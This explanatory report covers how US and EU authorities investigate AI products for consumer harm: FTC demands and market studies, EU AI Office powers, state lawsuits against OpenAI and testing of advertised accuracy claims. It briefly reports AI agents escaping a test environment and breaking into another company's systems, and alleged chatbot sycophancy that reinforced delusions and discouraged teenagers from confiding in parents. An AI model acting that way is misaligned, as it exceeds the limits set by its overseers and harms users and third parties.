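# Government audits of AI systems for consumer protection: who conducts them, what evidence they need and what testing can show

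## What an official audit of an AI system is and who can carry one out

On 30 September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers their technology may pose to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency opened the inquiry in the summer. To reach a finding, investigators have to establish what the companies promised, how the products behave in ordinary use, whether anyone was harmed, and what the companies knew. These questions require different evidence. A chatbot can also answer differently depending on the user, the conversation, the version and the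 day, so one bad answer does not show how it usually behaves.

An audit is a systematic examination against a stated standard by someone independent of the company. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it in much the same way, and the definition fits accounting as well as software. A company's own quality checks do not meet this definition, however careful they are. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

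An audit is also more than a test. According to Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, a test yields observations under particular conditions, while an audit has to judge whether those observations are enough for the conclusion. In their example, the maker of a program that classifies images claims that its accuracy stays above some minimum when the images carry a stated amount of random noise. A test can confirm that claim without showing how the program copes with fog or blur. Similarly, a chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request in the first message of a conversation is weak evidence of how it will respond to one in the fortieth.

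### Four inquiries that go by the same name

In an enforcement investigation, a public authority examines whether a particular company has broken the law. It acts for the public and can legally compel evidence. The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand, a compulsory order, like a subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) cites a New York Post report that the agency's chair was preparing such demands for AI executives. An investigation can end with no action, a lawsuit, or a consent order, which is a binding settlement that sets duties for the company without a trial.

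Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the Commission to conduct market studies, in which it orders companies to supply information about an industry without alleging that any of them broke the law. In September 2025 it sent 6(b) orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. These studies usually lead to a public report. They have no direct consequences for the companies, though what the staff learn may later prompt a case.

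Technical evaluations measure what a model or product does on a defined set of tasks. AI companies commission them, academics publish them, and governments run their own. The US federal government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. Its staff cannot make a developer change a model, even if they find that it gives dangerous answers.

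A recurring compliance audit checks at fixed intervals whether a company is meeting its existing duties. A private firm usually does the audit and the audited company usually pays for it, which threatens the firm's independence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo such an audit every year, and FTC consent orders often require outside assessments every two years. A bad report can give the authority grounds for an enforcement investigation.

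Work by people with no legal power is also called auditing. ProPublica, a news organisation, studied COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and found racial bias. Verma and colleagues count this study as an audit. Journalists can prompt a public inquiry with such a finding, but they cannot force the vendor to hand over its records.

The differences matter when someone cites a result. A company may say, perhaps truthfully, that a government laboratory tested its model and found no serious problem, but the evaluators probably never looked at the company's advertising.

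### The tests of deception and unfairness

US consumer protection law has no separate standard for AI. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and ABC News described the FTC's 2026 probe of OpenAI and Anthropic in those terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Investigators start with the claim as consumers encountered it, in an advertisement, an app-store page or a sign-up screen, and work out what a reasonable consumer would take it to mean. If the company aimed the product at a particular group, such as teenagers, they consider how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. Investigators can establish the meaning of an explicit claim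 from its wording, but may need a consumer survey for an implied one.

The FTC then has to show that the message is untrue, or that the company lacked substantiation, the evidence a company must have before making a factual claim. The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that any particular customer believed the claim.

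A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice can be unfair even if the company promised nothing. Investigators need evidence of injury, such as financial losses, medical records or a pattern of complaints. They also need to know whether users could have avoided the injury, which depends on whether a warning appeared, whether the risky setting was the default and whether people could leave. Finally, they have to weigh the injury against the benefits, which usually means asking what a safer version would have cost.

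The failure rate is the share of a defined set of uses in which the system does what the standard forbids. Its role depends on the legal test. Suppose the maker of a companion app advertises that the app never sends sexual content to minors. A few repeatable failures on accounts with a stated age of 13 would contradict that claim. If the maker advertises only that its filters reduce such content, the same failures prove little, and investigators have to measure how often the filters fail. An unfairness case requires both the failure rate and the number of users. At 10 million conversations a day, one failure in 10,000 conversations means 1,000 failures a day. Whether those failures amount to substantial injury depends on what happened to the users, which testing the chatbot cannot show.

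ABC News noted that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, but the agency usually cannot collect them for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Federal law reserves these penalties mainly for companies that break a specific rule or an earlier order.

### Accountability and safety are separate findings

Safety findings describe how a product behaves, in which uses, and how often, while accountability findings cover who decided to release it, what they had been told, and who answered for the result. A good finding on one doesn't guarantee a good finding on the other. A careful company may release a product with a fault that nobody could have foreseen, and a careless company that ignores its own engineers' warnings may still release a safe product by luck.

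The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes the risk a system poses from the conduct of the company behind it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the current Act, shows this in several places. Under Article 82, a national authority can order measures against a high-risk system (one used in hiring or school grading, for instance) that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people. Under Article 83, the authority can act because the technical documentation is missing, regardless of what the system does. Fines on the makers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, require a finding that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but the power to have such a model restricted or withdrawn does not.

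In the US, a deception case does not require proof that the company knew its claim was false. Knowledge matters later, when the agency seeks penalties or wants an executive to pay personally. A public interest law group that sued OpenAI in September 2026 accused the company of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice", as Walker reported. The group would need emails, test reports and meeting notes to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and evidence about the product and the people it might hurt to prove that the practice was unfair.

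### The object of the audit is the product people use

Consumers use a deployed system, which combines a model with instructions, filters, memory, tools and an interface. Two companies can build on the same model and sell products that behave quite differently if only one of them adds an age check and an output filter.

Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, chosen from 2,890 records, and report that failures can arise from interactions among components rather than from the model alone. This makes it hard to know when testing the model is enough. They drew up 43 requirements for auditing robustness, meaning whether a system keeps behaving acceptably when conditions change, and asked 128 practitioners how relevant they were. After reading the practitioners' comments, they added a requirement on external components and suppliers. The researchers have not yet tried the requirements in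 a real audit, so the list suggests what an auditor should examine but does not prove that these checks work.

Whether an AI system is legal can depend on parts outside the model, as a new EU ban shows. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits companies from placing on the market AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act to add the ban, applies it to systems whose makers intend that use. The ban also covers any system that lacks reasonable safeguards if its design or user-facing functions make such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. The legislators' examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, output filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a procedure for acting on reports of misuse. An authority that tested only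 the model would see the effect of the training but not of the other safeguards.

Investigators still have reason to test the model too. Hundreds of products can use the same model, so a fault in it may explain complaints about many of them, and a fixed model version is easier to test repeatedly than a live service. But before investigators can draw conclusions about the product a consumer bought, they must show that the fault gets through the filters and instructions around the model. They also have to date the result, because companies change their models and settings after release, and Owotogbe and colleagues warn that earlier evidence can then stop representing the current system.

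How far auditors can look depends on their access. Researchers distinguish three kinds:

- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. Anyone with an ordinary account has this.
- White-box access: the auditor can also inspect the model's internal numbers. These include its weights, which training sets, and its activations, the intermediate results it computes while producing an answer.
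- Outside-the-box access: the auditor can see material about the system, such as code, training data, internal tests, logs and records of decisions.

An authority can have every email and test report about a chatbot without being able to inspect its weights, so the types of access are not successive levels, even though their names suggest that they are. The authority may not need the weights for a consumer protection case, because it can use black-box tests to find out what users get and company records to find out what the company knew.

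### Who can compel what

The table compares the main authorities in the US and the EU. It includes one sector regulator, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which supervises vehicles and therefore automated driving.

| Authority | Evidence it can compel | Access to the AI system | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony; industry information through 6(b) orders | Staff can use the public product, and can demand code, logs and internal tests as records | Lawsuit, injunction, consent order; civil penalties mainly for breach of a rule or earlier order |
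| US state attorneys general | Documents and answers, usually testimony; details differ by state | Much the same as the FTC | Injunction, refunds and, in most states, civil penalties |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | Tests models that developers agree to provide or that anyone can obtain | Findings and guidance; no orders or fines |
| EU market surveillance authorities (national) | Documents and inspections; for high-risk systems, full documentation and training, validation and test data | Product samples; source code of high-risk systems as a last resort | Correction, withdrawal or recall; fines |
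| EU AI Office, for AI systems under its sole supervision | The same, plus explanations of the system and orders to retain data | Can order the company to give access to the system | Binding commitments, correction, withdrawal or recall; fines and daily penalties |
| EU AI Office, for general-purpose models | Documentation and other information needed to assess compliance | Its own evaluations, with access that can include source code | Risk-reduction measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
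| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Crash reports, records, answers, testimony | Can inspect and test vehicles | Recall; civil penalties |

In the US, the power to demand evidence and the expertise to test AI systems belong largely to different agencies. CAISI has the evaluators but cannot demand anything, so compelling a company to hand over records falls to agencies such as the FTC, which can demand nearly any record but has no AI laboratory of comparable standing. State attorneys general can act without waiting for either agency. Walker reported that Florida's attorney general asked a court on 28 September 2026 for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging inadequate safety measures. The vehicle regulator looks for safety defects, so it does not have to show that the manufacturer misled anyone.

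The EU has put both powers into one body, the European Commission's AI Office. The Digital Omnibus, adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act, and the Office's sole authority over certain AI systems began on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Its enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models began the same day.

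Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is in the first group because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. A start-up that builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's model remains under its national authority. If that authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the Office to obtain that information, and the Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. Even where one company makes both the model and the system, the Office does not have sole authority in several areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, parts of finance, and products such as medical devices that have their own EU safety rules.

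The Office can open a case after a complaint or on its own initiative. Its staff may send a simple request for information, which the company may ignore, although it can be fined for a false or misleading reply. They may instead issue a formal decision, which the company must answer. During an inspection they can copy records, question staff and seal offices, but they can enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their work elsewhere. This makes the powers the Office can use remotely more important, especially the power to order access to the system and explanations of it. A company that doesn't comply faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day. The Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it makes a finding of non-compliance, and it must publish the final decision.

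National authorities can ask for source code only if they need it to judge whether a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements and testing based on the company's data and documents has failed to settle the matter. This power is of little use at present because the Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules. Until then, the rules most relevant to a consumer chatbot are the bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. EU product rules already let national authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to do this remotely, which for an online service comes close to running an undercover account.

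Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. Misleading advertising falls under separate EU consumer law, so a consumer authority with a case about the same chatbot would probably have to gather much of the evidence again. The Commission published draft procedural rules on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a cap of ten years, and companies would see the file only through outside advisers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

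Staffing may matter more than any of these provisions. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers were about to start (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National preparations also lag. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Yicai reporter 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

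## Company documents and sworn testimony

An authority that can compel evidence usually starts with the company's records. Test reports, messages and sign-offs are often the only evidence of what staff knew when they released a product.

### How investigators build the record

Before FTC staff can send compulsory demands, the commissioners must vote on a resolution that describes the conduct under investigation, and the demands can cover only that conduct. In November 2023 the commissioners approved a ten-year resolution covering products that use AI or claim to, so staff don't need a new one for each AI company.

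The demand defines its terms, sets a period, lists documents and questions, and gives a deadline. Definitions matter a good deal with AI. If investigators ask for safety tests of "ChatGPT", the company might leave out tests its engineers ran on the underlying model months earlier under a code name. If they ask for everything about safety, the company may challenge the request in court as too burdensome, and investigators may miss the one useful message among millions of others.

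Evidence can disappear before anyone asks for it, because companies delete logs on a schedule, overwrite the instructions that steer a chatbot and retire old models. US law requires a company to keep relevant material once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a letter from an attorney general makes it hard to dispute when that duty began. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI such a letter on 3 August 2026 on behalf of 15 states. The month before, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter lists 11 categories of material to keep, including OpenAI's internal reviews of the break-in and any earlier complaints or recommendations about safeguards during testing. The attorneys general warned of court sanctions if evidence goes missing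 and demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against whistleblowers. They also asked OpenAI to stop the kind of test that had led to the break-in, though only a court could have ordered it to stop.

Companies can also change or remove their public claims, so investigators need dated copies of web pages and advertisements from early on. ChatGPT's settings page once described its memory feature as making the chatbot "more helpful as you chat", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, and the company later changed the wording.

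After the demand arrives, FTC rules require the two sides to meet within 14 days to negotiate. A company that objects has 20 days to petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. The petition normally becomes public, so a company that wants to keep the investigation quiet has a reason to compromise. If a company ignores a civil investigative demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance because it cannot impose a fine itself. A company that defies the court risks contempt.

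The company usually delivers documents in batches, after searching the files of employees whom both sides have agreed on. It can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers if it lists them. If lawyers ran an internal inquiry, the company may be able to withhold the most interesting documents from it. Some inquiries also produce few documents. Florida's complaint, relying on an article in The New Yorker, alleges that an outside investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, produced no written report. The investigation took place after the board dismissed and reinstated him in 2023. If there is no report, the authority would have to question the people involved.

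A company can rarely refuse to answer because the information is a trade secret. Federal law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets and exempts compelled material from public records requests, so the dispute is usually about who else may see it. The FTC can share material with state attorneys general who promise confidentiality. An agency without an AI laboratory may want an outside expert to examine a chatbot's hidden instructions or filter settings, and the company may object that the expert also works for a competitor. If the case goes to court, a judge decides which exhibits stay sealed.

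Investigators generally take testimony after reading the documents, so they can ask people about particular messages they wrote. FTC witnesses answer under oath with a lawyer beside them. The agency can also require a company to choose a witness to speak for it on listed subjects, which makes it harder for each employee to point to somebody else. Florida's complaint illustrates why both kinds of evidence are useful. It alleges that in 2023 Altman told a colleague that a new model did not need a safety review, citing legal advice, and that OpenAI's general counsel, when asked, was "confused where sam got that impression". A message written at the time is better evidence than a recollection three years later. But it doesn't show whether Altman misled his colleague or misunderstood a lawyer, so investigators would have to ask everyone in the exchange.

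An agency may close a case because the evidence is weak or other cases are more urgent, so closing it does not clear the company. A company that settles usually does not admit wrongdoing, and much of the record stays confidential. Once a lawsuit begins, both sides can demand evidence from each other, and exhibits may become public at trial.

### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

The 6(b) orders of 11 September 2025 went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, after the commissioners voted 3–0 to issue them. According to its announcement, the FTC wanted to know how the companies measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after releasing a chatbot. The companies also had to explain how they make money from users' engagement, enforce their age limits, approve the characters their chatbots play, use what people tell the chatbots,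 and warn users and parents about risks.

The items on testing and revenue are more useful when read together. Staff can compare the harm a company looked for before release with the harm it found afterwards, then check whether it fixed a problem when the fix would have shortened conversations and so reduced its revenue. Because seven companies get the same questions, staff can also see which precautions are common in the industry, and a company that skipped a common one will find it harder to argue that it was impractical. The method's weakness is that companies describe themselves. A written account of a monitoring programme, probably drafted with lawyers, may be accurate and still leave out how often employees ignored the alerts.

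Commissioner Meador voted for the study partly because of press reports about Meta's internal guidance, and he left open the possibility of "appropriately targeted" law enforcement inquiries afterwards (*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, 2025). Reuters reported that the guidance had expressly allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Testers might have found such conversations and taken them for a malfunction, but the guidance, if the report is right, shows that people at Meta had approved them.

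The FTC appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026, almost 15 months after the orders. On 23 June, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) described the report as forthcoming. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, told Miller and Swift that the report could give lawmakers evidence in a debate that relies on anecdotes and prominent incidents. It would also inform the FTC's enforcement.

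The delay is not unusual. The FTC (2025) published its staff report on investments in AI developers a year after sending orders in January 2024, and its study of social media and video companies took almost four years. Chatbots change faster than that, so a report in 2027 based on answers from late 2025 would describe products that many of the companies had since replaced.

### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

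The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, two weeks after confirming its investigation. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long. In them, the FTC asks for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of the companies' privacy policies. Curi's account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concern possible consumer protection violations, but declined to say more.

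The choice of subjects suggests how the FTC might build a deception case: by comparing the claims in a company's marketing materials with its records of incidents and safeguards. For example, if a company told customers that its agents could not act outside limits the customers set, an incident report from the month before describing an agent that did so would cast doubt on the claim. The report's distribution list would show who knew about the incident.

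An unfairness case over the Hugging Face break-in would be harder. The agents attacked another company's computers, so the FTC would have to connect the attack to an injury to consumers, perhaps through their personal data. The security files might contain evidence of such an injury or show that there was none.

Curi's source also said that the FTC plans to compel leading AI executives to testify about their products, and that demands to other AI organisations will follow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, is probably one of them. Bot Mutiny, summarising CBS, lists it among the organisations from which the agency planned to request information, while Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, counts it among the subjects of the investigation. An evaluator's files would be valuable whether it is under investigation or only a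 source of information. They hold drafts, test results and correspondence with the developer, so investigators can check whether the developer handed over its side of the correspondence.

No testimony, lawsuit or settlement in the investigation appears to have become public by early December.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

One group of states demanded records before deciding whether to sue. Florida and eight other states sued on the evidence they already had, and can now seek OpenAI's files through the courts.

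The first group is a coalition of 42 states. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on the coalition's behalf on 12 June 2026. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena demands records on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, consumer and health data, and how ChatGPT treats minors and older people. The states also asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The same coalition had written to OpenAI and four other companies in December 2025, urging them to protect vulnerable users, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody had raised the problem before the subpoena. About a week before the subpoena, OpenAI had filed confidentially to list its shares, and Harvey notes that it must disclose an investigation of this size to investors. The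 attorneys general will be able to compare what OpenAI tells investors with what they find in its files.

OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively with the attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The coalition was still investigating in mid-October.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint names Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities. The ten counts include deceptive and unfair practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Florida's consumer law allows those penalties only if a company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state has a financial reason to prove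 what OpenAI knew.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings (PBS NewsHour, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*, 2026). The state was more careful in its complaint, where it pleaded OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", which means that it believes the allegations but cannot yet vouch for them. None of the footnotes to the complaint's factual allegations cites a document that OpenAI handed over to Florida. The internal material comes from newspapers, former employees and the 2026 trial of a suit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, an early backer of the company.

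| Allegation in Florida's complaint | Evidence the complaint cites | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told families that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers | OpenAI's own posts and web pages | Drafts, approvals and research on how parents understood the message |
| ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal 16-year-old, Adam Raine | Chat excerpts in his family's lawsuit | The full log, with the model version and any safety alerts |
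| OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people talking | A Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations; OpenAI's admission that one model was "overly supportive" | Design documents and experiments on how long users stayed |
| OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week for its GPT-4o model | Mainly press accounts of what employees said | Test plans and results, launch approvals, messages between safety staff and Altman |
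| OpenAI gave a long-term safety team 1–2% of its computing power after promising 20% | An article in The New Yorker | Records of how it allocated its computers |
| OpenAI's leaders put profit ahead of its original mission | Diary entries by its president, Greg Brockman, from the Musk trial | Board papers and testimony about what he meant |

The public statements are the most solid evidence, because OpenAI can hardly dispute having made them, but some may also help its defence. In a 2023 technical report, the company wrote that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input. Florida treats this as proof that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI can reply that it published the warning, although few ChatGPT users read technical reports.

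Florida's evidence from conversations is vivid but selective, because most of the excerpts come from private lawsuits and news articles, whose writers tend to quote the worst passages. State prosecutors had read the chat logs of the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University before opening a criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office, yet the civil complaint quotes those conversations mostly from a suit by a victim's widow. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people in two shootings to seek real-world support, according to Mix 106.3's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*. A log could contain both that encouragement and the passages Florida complains of, so a court would need to see the whole log.

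The allegation about GPT-4o depends most on documents nobody outside OpenAI has seen. Florida says that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release in 2024, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Employees told reporters that the testing was rushed. If the documents exist, they would show what the staff asked for, what they feared and who refused. They might also show that the staff wanted to test for something other than the harm in the lawsuits. OpenAI also checks for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, before major releases, and a rushed test for those risks would prove little about how the model responds to a lonely teenager.

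A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for the temporary injunction that Walker reported. It would bar OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). No ruling on the request appears to be public.

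Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. California sued separately in November over the Hugging Face break-in. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the eight accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). These allegations concern ChatGPT's conversations, but the states also claim that OpenAI's public statements misled people into thinking its safety testing was adequate.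 They can prove that claim only by finding out what testing took place.

Arkansas filed a 73-page complaint against OpenAI under its deceptive practices law and a children's privacy law. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. The state also wants a judge to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Arkansas will need evidence about current safeguards to justify this request, which goes well beyond correcting an advertisement.

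Platformer traces the states' strategy to New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children. The state argued that Meta knew they were not. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It also said outside experts review its policies and ChatGPT's behaviour, and that a review of its "misaligned models" had found nothing close to the July break-in. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app.

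Some of OpenAI's answers are figures from its own data. It told reporters that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are minors, according to AsiaOne. The average also hides the heavy users the lawsuits are about. If 97 teenagers in 100 spend ten minutes a day and three spend two and a half hours, the average is still about 14 minutes. The states should ask for the full distribution of time spent and for the method OpenAI uses to estimate age.

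### The dispute over what a developer answers for

Compelled records are useful to the FTC only if the law makes the company responsible for what they reveal, and the agency has changed its emphasis on that responsibility. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Commissioners Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts, Ferguson insisted on the proof of injury that an unfairness case requires. He thought that punishing a developer because customers might misuse a general-purpose tool would stretch the FTC's authority and discourage innovation. At the end of 2025 the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, withdrew the order, concluding that the original case had not met the legal requirements and had placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

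After the Hugging Face break-in, he emphasised the company's responsibility. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing AI agents as if they were people, because companies could use such language to escape liability for outcomes they had caused. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

The two positions can be reconciled, because one can hold companies responsible for their own agents without holding them responsible for every possible misuse by a customer. Rytr's customers would have had to post the fake reviews themselves, and the objection was that the FTC had not proved an injury. OpenAI ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the intrusion had already happened.

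Most of the states' allegations fall between these cases. A user asks ChatGPT for dangerous advice, gets it, and acts on it. The user's decision might break the link to the developer under the reasoning of the Rytr dissent, while the reasoning of the September speech would hold OpenAI responsible for making a product that produced the advice. The state suits don't depend on Ferguson's view, because they rest on state law. Internal records could be decisive for the FTC, because it is much harder to object that misuse is only speculative if a company's staff had been reading reports of actual injuries for months.

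Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers from this a de facto federal standard that businesses need tamper-proof logs of who authorised an agent's task, what permissions it had and which limits applied. This is a commentator's interpretation of one remark, and the FTC has adopted no such rule. Keeping such logs is still sensible, because a company without them will struggle to show that its agent exceeded its instructions.

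### What company records can prove

Internal records are most useful for showing what a company knew about a problem. Investigators need a dated report of the problem and evidence that it reached someone who could act. A single email from a worried engineer proves only that the engineer was concerned. A test report that shows the same failure, followed by a launch approval from a manager who had received it, is much stronger evidence. Testimony can establish whether the manager read the report.

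Records are also good evidence of the choices a company made. If staff proposed an age check and executives rejected it because it would lose users, investigators learn that a safer version was available and roughly how many users the company expected to lose. Both facts are relevant to whether the company's conduct was unfair. The public wording of a company's promises is easy to find, but drafts and market research can show what the company expected people to believe.

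If OpenAI advertised a safeguard and could produce no test of it, the missing evidence would itself support a deception case. In an unfairness case, missing evidence is a problem, because investigators can't subpoena a failure rate that nobody at the company measured, such as how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers.

Even a complete file of documents and testimony describes the past, and the product may have changed since then. Florida's complaint links GPT-4o to five of the people whose cases it describes, including Raine. By the time the state sued, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. AsiaOne notes that all the allegations in the October suits may predate that version. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current product is any less dangerous,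 and Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Messages from 2024 may be enough to win penalties for OpenAI's conduct that year, but a judge deciding whether teenagers can use ChatGPT next year will also want tests of the version they would use.

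## Tests of what companies claim in advertising

Testing a product requires a standard to compare the results with, and people often disagree about what an AI system ought to do. A company that advertises a specific figure supplies that standard. If it says its software is right 98% of the time, investigators only have to find out whether that is true, not decide whether 98% is good enough for a school or a hospital.

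A government agency may not have to run a test to check an advertising claim. The FTC can ask a company for the evidence behind its claim and check whether that evidence covers the product sold, the uses advertised and the period when the advertisement ran. An agency without an AI laboratory can do this if it has the documents and someone who understands statistics.

### From a claim to a measurement: Workado

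Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It promised on its website 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and other programs. Limited use was free, and for about a year customers could pay $49 a month for unlimited use, according to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*.

Auditors first turn such a claim into a measurable statement, in this case that the tool correctly labels 98.3% of the texts customers submit. They then decide which uses the test should cover. Workado sold mainly to advertisers, marketers, students and other writers, so a fair test would use marketing copy, blog posts and essays, and the AI-written ones would come from several programs.

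Workado used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado advertised the students' result for academic text but ran no tests on the different kind of text its customers submitted.

The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. In its press release, the FTC confused the second figure with accuracy, which is the share of all texts labelled correctly, and said the tool was 53% accurate. If both figures come from a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human ones.

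At those rates, the same model would be about 92% accurate if one text in ten came from an AI, and about 57% accurate if nine in ten did. A seller could raise the advertised figure by changing the share of AI-written texts in the test, so auditors should set that share before testing.

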